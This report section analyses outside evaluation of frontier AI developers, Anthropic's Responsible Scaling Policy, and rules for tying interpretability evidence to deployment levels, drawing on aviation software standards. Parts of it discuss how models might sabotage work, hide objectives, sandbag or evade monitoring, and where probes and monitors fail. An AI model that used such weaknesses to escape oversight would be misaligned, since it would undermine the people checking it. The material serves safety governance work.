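
In September 2026, the largest developers promised outsiders much deeper access. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Several companies then signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluation partnership on 18 September 2026, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Embedded evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and question the staff who make decisions about it. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

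The arrangement raised doubts about independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

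Publication proved harder to agree on than access. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication and worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

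On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier.
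- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
- METR has the highest tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. But customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits.

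The exclusion of architecture matters most for internal evidence, because an evaluator repeating a patching experiment has to know which components exist and where they sit in the network. METR might still be able to use internal tools that return a probe score or steer a chosen feature, but it would be relying on Anthropic's software to work as described. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A disputed finding about a hidden objective would be a good reason to share them.

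Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or set the terms of the examination.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk well before it had embedded staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places.

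In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In the August 2026 Risk Report, internal evidence bears mainly on the section about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

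Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone. They could usefully check whether a finding supported the company's conclusion, but they could not test whether a feature labelled "concealment" also responded to other things, or whether steering had damaged the model.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

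Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's related study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

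METR's access makes Anthropic's claims less fragile in Seth and Sankarapu's sense, because someone outside the company has seen the evidence. The public still depends on METR's judgement, and a second evaluator would need similar access to check whether METR had made a mistake.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff were assembling transcripts for METR in August when they noticed that their first search had missed some, which led them to a fourth incident.

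### Outside work on activations

No one is known to have independently repeated a probe, steering or patching result in any of these reviews. The UK AI Security Institute seems better placed to attempt this. Seth and Sankarapu report that it evaluated more than 30 advanced models in 2024 and 2025, mostly by testing their behaviour, and had voluntary grey-box access to some of them. They add that it does not typically publish reproducible probe or circuit results that bear on a specific regulatory claim.

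AISI's work on lie-detection probes shows that it has the expertise to examine model internals, but its study of Claude Mythos 5's attacks relied on simulations and questioning. No one outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the company's analysis of Mythos 5's internals.

Anthropic could let AISI repeat the analysis without giving it the weights. It could share the activations from the relevant transcripts, and activations from permitted tasks for comparison, so that AISI could train its own probes. This would reveal a little about the architecture, such as the length of each activation vector. To test whether the model's private beliefs influenced its actions, AISI would also need a way to change the activations and rerun the model.

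## Tying deployment levels to the evidence

Even if AISI repeated Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 and got the same result, no rule would determine how that result should affect deployment. Developers and standards bodies have built several graded schemes that call for stronger safeguards or closer examination as risk increases, but the best-known ones for AI do not specify how much evidence from a model's internals each deployment level needs. Aviation has a scheme with roughly the right structure, though its central measure does not apply to neural networks.

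### Anthropic's policy before version 3.0

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter measures at each higher level. Anthropic had not yet written the measures for ASL-4, but expected that they might depend on unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to demonstrate "mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways.

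By May 2025, the policy worked through capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out roughly these steps.

1. Anthropic checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested thoroughly.
2. If it is, Anthropic tests whether the model falls far enough below each threshold. One threshold is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.
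3. If Anthropic can't show this, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold and applies stricter safeguards.
4. Anthropic may deploy the model once those safeguards are in place and it has confirmed that the model doesn't need the next set.

Under this scheme, uncertainty counted against release. A model that crossed the researcher threshold also needed an affirmative case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk from models pursuing misaligned goals. The case had to include evidence on alignment, but the policy did not specify what kind.

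The thresholds became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the researcher threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, and two weeks later it rewrote the policy.

### Version 3.0 and a retired goal

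Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the fixed levels with a general standard that a developer should make a strong argument for safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

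When people rely heavily on AI systems in high-stakes settings, one recommendation is that the developer argue that these systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. At first, the argument may rest on the systems' limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of restrictions, monitoring, tests of whether a model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic's own plan includes interpretability at a higher threshold, where AI can automate the work of large research teams. The company's alignment assessments should then "meaningfully" incorporate it, but the plan sets no minimum result.

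thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy has no gate before deployment, and that a developer who only has to convince itself can always do so. The research organisation GovAI is more sympathetic. On balance, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that companies won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. A fixed demand for mechanistic proof would probably have failed as soon as a model reached it. But under the new wording, a developer can build a "strong argument" around almost any amount of internal evidence, including none.

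Other companies' frameworks are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's, in a version older than 3.0, scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can work out how much evidence is enough. For loss of control, most frameworks described research directions instead of safeguards.

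In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of using interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" in alignment assessments, and of testing those assessments on deliberately misaligned models (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). It was highly confident of achieving the other parts of the goal but only moderately confident about interpretability, partly because that work might not be finished before a release.

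The goal was due on 1 October. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) retired it without a replacement, saying that it wanted to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective. It reported that all recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, and that it had tested its arguments on misaligned models less extensively than intended. It did not estimate how much interpretability had added to the behavioural methods. That estimate was the part of the goal most relevant to release decisions, because a developer can publish internal evidence with every model without learning anything that behavioural tests had missed.

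### Levels of capability, audit and autonomy

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. In 2025, two of these levels concerned a model's ability to undermine human control. At the lower level, the company proposed automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, the model might evade control despite such monitoring, and the company treated how to prevent this as an open research question. Monitors that read the model's activations would matter most at this higher level.

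Other schemes grade the audit instead of the model. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies. The levels range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, has seven levels of evaluation. At the lowest, evaluators mainly check that the product's security functions work. From the fourth level they also examine source code, and at the seventh the developer must verify the design with formal mathematical methods. A higher level means that evaluators checked the developer's claims more thoroughly, so a product with narrow claims can reach a high level and still be insecure. Similarly, a developer who has run five interpretability methods on a model has examined it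 more closely than one who ran two, but the model may be no safer.

The closest scheme to a scale of deployment levels is the five tiers of autonomy that Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose in a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. At T0 the system can only read and suggest. At T2 it carries out multi-step tasks, but a person approves every material action. At T4 it acts without approval within limits that software enforces. Each profile covers one configured system, including its tools and credentials, and states what it may do, where, and under which controls.

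Evidence for a profile comes in three grades: records the bank compiles itself, tests the bank runs in its own environment, and the same tests run by an independent assessor. A system that fails a safety minimum gets no profile, however good its average performance. Hsu and colleagues leave explainability out of scope, so an agent could hold an independently verified profile at T4 without anyone having examined its activations.

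### How aviation ties inspection to harm

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that an aircraft's software is safe enough. Engineers assign the software a level based on the harm its failure could cause. As the potential harm rises, developers have to meet more objectives, involve independent people in more of them, and test the code's structure more thoroughly.

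| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No structural requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No structural requirement |

Suppose an alarm sounds if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, or if the crew is testing the alarm. A developer can cover every statement with just one test, in which the alarm sounds. Covering the decision also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At Level A, the developer must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the other two stay the same, which takes four tests.

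| Test | Aircraft low | Gear up | Crew testing | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

Comparing tests 1 and 2 isolates the effect of altitude, comparing tests 1 and 3 isolates the effect of the gear, and comparing tests 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the crew's test.

Developers write these tests from the software's requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Measuring coverage can therefore help reveal hidden behaviour. For example, a secret function that activates on a particular date would probably show up as code that no test had reached, and someone would have to account for it.

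Researchers have not agreed on what unit to count when measuring test coverage of a neural network. In most designs, nearly every weight takes part in processing every token, so a single prompt would give almost complete statement coverage and reveal nothing. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed counting how many neurons a set of tests activates, but Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that raising this count did not make tests better at finding defects.

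Features look like a better unit for measuring coverage, but their number depends on the sparse autoencoder used to find them. Suppose a set of tests activates 9,000 of the 10,000 features in a small autoencoder. The same tests might activate 40,000 of the 100,000 features in a larger one. Coverage would fall from 90% to 40% even though the model and the tests were the same, and a developer could report the higher figure. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random seed would also replace many of the features.

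Even covering every single feature would not be enough, because harmless features can form a harmful circuit. A dictionary of 10,000 features contains about 50 million pairs, and nobody has a list of requirements that specifies which combinations belong in the model. Aviation engineers must resolve the occasional piece of unexplained code, but in a language model most of the computation would count as unexplained.

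Some of the scheme still applies. A developer can require more scrutiny and independence when a failure could do more harm, and can report how much of the computation its methods left unexplained. But no coverage figure could do what testing every condition does at Level A.

### Four rules for using internal evidence

Without such a figure, a developer or regulator needs some other rule for what internal evidence may change. There are four main candidates:

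- a requirement rule, under which a developer must present internal evidence of a set standard above some deployment level
- a one-way rule, under which a bad internal finding lowers the permitted level but a clean one never raises it
- a proportional rule, under which internal evidence counts according to how often the method detects defects and raises false alarms
- a no-role rule, under which release decisions formally ignore internal evidence until the methods mature

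The requirement rule requires internal evidence where it is most needed. A claim that a model has no hidden objective matters most when the model could do irreversible harm, and behavioural tests support such claims poorly. A firm requirement would also give developers a reason to fund better methods. But nobody can meet a demanding standard today, so a company under commercial pressure is likely to weaken the standard instead of waiting. Anthropic abandoned its safety levels before its early idea for ASL-4 had become a requirement. A weak standard that everyone passes would be worse than none, because customers and regulators would treat passing it as assurance.

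One reason for the one-way rule is that a false clearance, which exposes people to a dangerous model, is worse than a false alarm, which delays a release. Another is that, at plausible detection rates, a search that finds nothing changes the probability of a hidden objective much less than a positive result does. The rule also gives developers no reason to present a weak search as reassurance.

But each added method raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer uses five methods that each wrongly flag 10% of clean models, and their mistakes are unrelated, $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, of clean models will get at least one bad finding. A developer who uses a single method will have far fewer delays, so the rule gives developers a reason to use fewer methods. Regulators could remove much of this incentive by making the searches mandatory. A bad finding could then trigger a temporary hold, which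 ends if the developer's follow-up tests contradict the finding. The developer would also have to say beforehand which results count as bad.

The proportional rule is the most defensible in principle, since it uses both good and bad findings and gives weak methods little influence. It would also push developers to publish error rates. Its weakness is that it depends on the quality of those rates. To show with 95% confidence that a method detects at least 90% of defects, researchers would need 29 successes in 29 attempts, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. To show that it wrongly flags at most 10% of clean models, they would need to test it on 29 clean models with no false alarms.

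The defects would also have to differ substantially from each other. AuditBench's 56 models cover only 14 behaviours in one underlying network, so they provide far fewer than 56 separate tests. Whoever picks the planted defects can pick easy ones, and even if they don't, a method may do worse on a defect that arises in ordinary training. A precise detection rate for planted defects can therefore differ from the rate that matters for the deployment decision.

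Supporters of the no-role rule can point out that it protects the methods as well as the decision. If a reading can delay a release, staff have a reason to retrain the model until the reading disappears, even if the problem remains. If the reading has no formal consequence, researchers can investigate freely and report what they find. But managers could also ignore a worrying result without breaking any rule. "Mature" is also undefined, so the exclusion could last indefinitely, while models' written reasoning becomes a less reliable source of warning.

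### A summariser and a grid agent

The rules give very different results for low and high deployment levels. A document summariser that reads contracts and returns a page of text for an employee to use belongs in tier T0 because it has no tools. At the other extreme, T4, an electricity company gives an agent write access to the software that opens and closes circuit breakers and lets it act without approval.

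Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for connecting evidence to authorisation decisions, separates the expected loss from a system's failures into three factors:

$$E[L] = P(F)\;P(H \mid F)\;E[S \mid H, F]$$

Here $F$ is a failure, $H$ is harm that gets past the controls, and $S$ is the severity of that harm. Suppose the summariser makes a serious error in one document in 100, one in 200 of those errors leads to harm, and the harm costs \$1,000 on average. The expected loss is \$0.05 per document. Suppose the agent fails in only one action in 100,000, but half of its failures get past the controls and each of those costs \$50 million. The expected loss is \$250 per action, or 5,000 times as much, although the agent fails one-thousandth as often. Srivastava warns against using the formula for harms that can't be priced, such as deaths in a blackout. Taking those harms into account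 would make the difference larger.

The requirement rule imposes no requirements on the summariser, and little is lost under the no-role rule, because people can compare summaries with the documents. Under the proportional rule, the developer would spend heavily on measuring detection rates for a product that can do little harm. The one-way rule could even put the product on hold without protecting anyone, because a feature labelled "concealment" might be active whenever the summariser reads a contract about fraud.

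For the grid agent, the requirement rule amounts to a ban until someone can supply evidence that current methods can't provide. The electricity company could still use the model at a lower level, with an engineer approving each switching action. That is sensible if the engineers actually review each action before approving it. Hsu and colleagues would reject a claim of human approval if the logs showed people accepting actions by reflex.

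Under the one-way rule, signs of concealment would suspend the agent's write access until investigators had explained them. A search that found none would leave the agent with whatever access its behavioural tests and controls justified. Under the proportional rule, a clean search by a method with a 30% detection rate would have nearly the same result, because it would be such weak evidence. The two rules differ when a method has an excellent record. If the method had found 29 of 29 planted defects, the proportional rule could support giving the agent more authority after a clean search, even though the planted defects may be quite unlike anything in the agent.

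The no-role rule does worst here. The decision would rest on controls and behavioural tests, and even three million clean runs in a simulated grid would put an upper limit on the failure rate only under simulated conditions. If a reading of the agent's internals suggested that it was concealing something, no rule would require the company to withdraw the agent's access.

The interpretability evidence required should depend on the level of deployment. Low levels should require none. Levels from the middle of the scale upwards should require a search for defects, and any defect found should count against the model. Finding no defects should count in the model's favour only if the search method has a good record of detecting varied defects that the method's developers did not choose, and of not reporting defects in clean models.

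### A scale from internal testing to high-stakes autonomy

The table below applies this approach to five deployment levels. It is this report's own synthesis, and no developer or regulator has adopted it.

| Deployment level | Claims needed | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence | Independence | What current methods can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in a sealed environment | The model can't reach real systems | Attempts to break out of the enclosure; capability tests | Optional, to find problems early | A separate team in the company | Enough, because the main claim is about the enclosure |
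| Limited release to vetted users | Serious failures are rare, and users would notice and report them | Failure rates with upper limits; close monitoring of early use | A check on whether good results depend on evaluation awareness | Outsiders repeat some behavioural tests | Useful leads and partial explanations of test results |
| General release with little power to act | Safeguards withstand determined attackers | Attacks by skilled testers; tests on realistic traffic | The same check; any activation monitors tested on long prompts and new attacks | Outsiders test the model and its safeguards | Good monitors for known kinds of misuse, weaker ones for unfamiliar attacks |
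| Agent whose material actions need approval | The agent stays within its authority, and people can judge what they approve | Long tasks with real tools; tests of the approval step | A required search for signs of concealment, with error rates; bad findings lead to a hold | An outside evaluator sees activations and internal records | Explanations of some incidents; error rates from planted defects only |
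| High-stakes autonomy | The model has no dangerous hidden objective, or the controls would contain it | Very large test runs; tests of the controls against a deliberately hostile model | A required search with proven error rates on varied defects, and an account of unexplained computation | An outside evaluator reruns the analysis on the production weights | Too little to show that no such objective exists, so the case has to rest on containment |

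An agent that writes training code for its developer belongs in one of the last two rows, even if no customer has access to it, because it is not in a sealed environment. Anthropic's policy treats sabotage as most plausible in the near term inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

The required search in the fourth row would cause many holds at first. In the sandbagging game, a team with probes and transcripts flagged all three benign models. Developers could shorten the holds by agreeing on follow-up tests in advance, such as comparing a forbidden task with a permitted one that needs the same commands.

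### When evidence expires

A level is justified only as long as the evidence still describes the system in use. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence should have an expiry date, a record of the exact configuration that testers examined, and a list of what the result depends on. If $D(e)$ is that list for a piece of evidence $e$, and $\Delta$ is the set of things that have changed, the evidence needs review whenever

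$$D(e) \cap \Delta \neq \varnothing$$

For example, a deception probe depends on the model's weights, the layer it reads and the length of the prompts. A software lock that stops an agent from opening more than two breakers an hour depends on the permission settings and the list of tools. If the developer fine-tunes the model, the probe's results expire, but the lock's test results remain valid. Srivastava presents this scheme as a specification that nobody has yet validated, and it works only if people list every dependency.

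Almost all internal evidence depends on the weights, so it becomes outdated more easily than evidence about external controls. The next table, also a synthesis, shows how common changes would affect the evidence.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that may survive | What to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Failure rates, probe thresholds, feature labels, steering results | Tests of limits that software enforces | Main behavioural tests; probes on labelled examples; checks that key features recur; steering with controls |
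| A newly trained network | All behavioural and internal evidence about the old one | Tests of limits that software enforces | Everything, with new probes, autoencoders and transcoders |
| New tools or permissions | Results from agent tasks, limits on possible harm, tests of the lock | Internal findings on the old kinds of prompt | Agent tasks and containment tests; monitors and readouts on text that the tools return |
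| A longer context | Miss rates and false-alarm rates of monitors; audits of long tasks | Results on short prompts | Monitors and audits at the new length |
| A new system prompt or safeguard setting | Refusal rates and tests of safeguards | Dictionaries and other descriptions of the weights | Behavioural tests, and any steering or probe result that used the old prompt |

The effect of giving a model new tools is easy to underestimate because its weights stay the same. An autoencoder that worked well on chat may reconstruct activations badly when the model reads pages of output from a control system. Longer contexts can cause similar failures, as with the simple Gemini probe that missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

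Developers' existing triggers for new tests mostly track capability. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to consider a full reassessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one (training compute, adjusted for better methods), or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The current policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model than those it has already analysed. These triggers suit questions about what a model can do, but a small round of fine-tuning that adds no capability could leave a probe reading the wrong direction without setting off any of them. Any change to the weights should therefore trigger new tests of evidence from the model's internals.

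The developer also has to know that the deployed weights are the ones it tested. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it mainly to guard against attackers who tamper with models, but the same check could confirm that the production model has the same weights as the model that was probed.

Methods differ in how long they take to repeat before each release. Anthropic's automated search for ways around its biological-weapons classifiers took 24 to 48 hours, while its bug bounties took weeks or months. The search also matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons. Probes are quick to retrain if the labelled examples still apply. Attribution graphs take much longer, because the developer must train new transcoders and have people interpret the graphs. A developer that releases a new model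 every two months could have fresh behavioural results and probes for each one, but probably not fresh attribution graphs.
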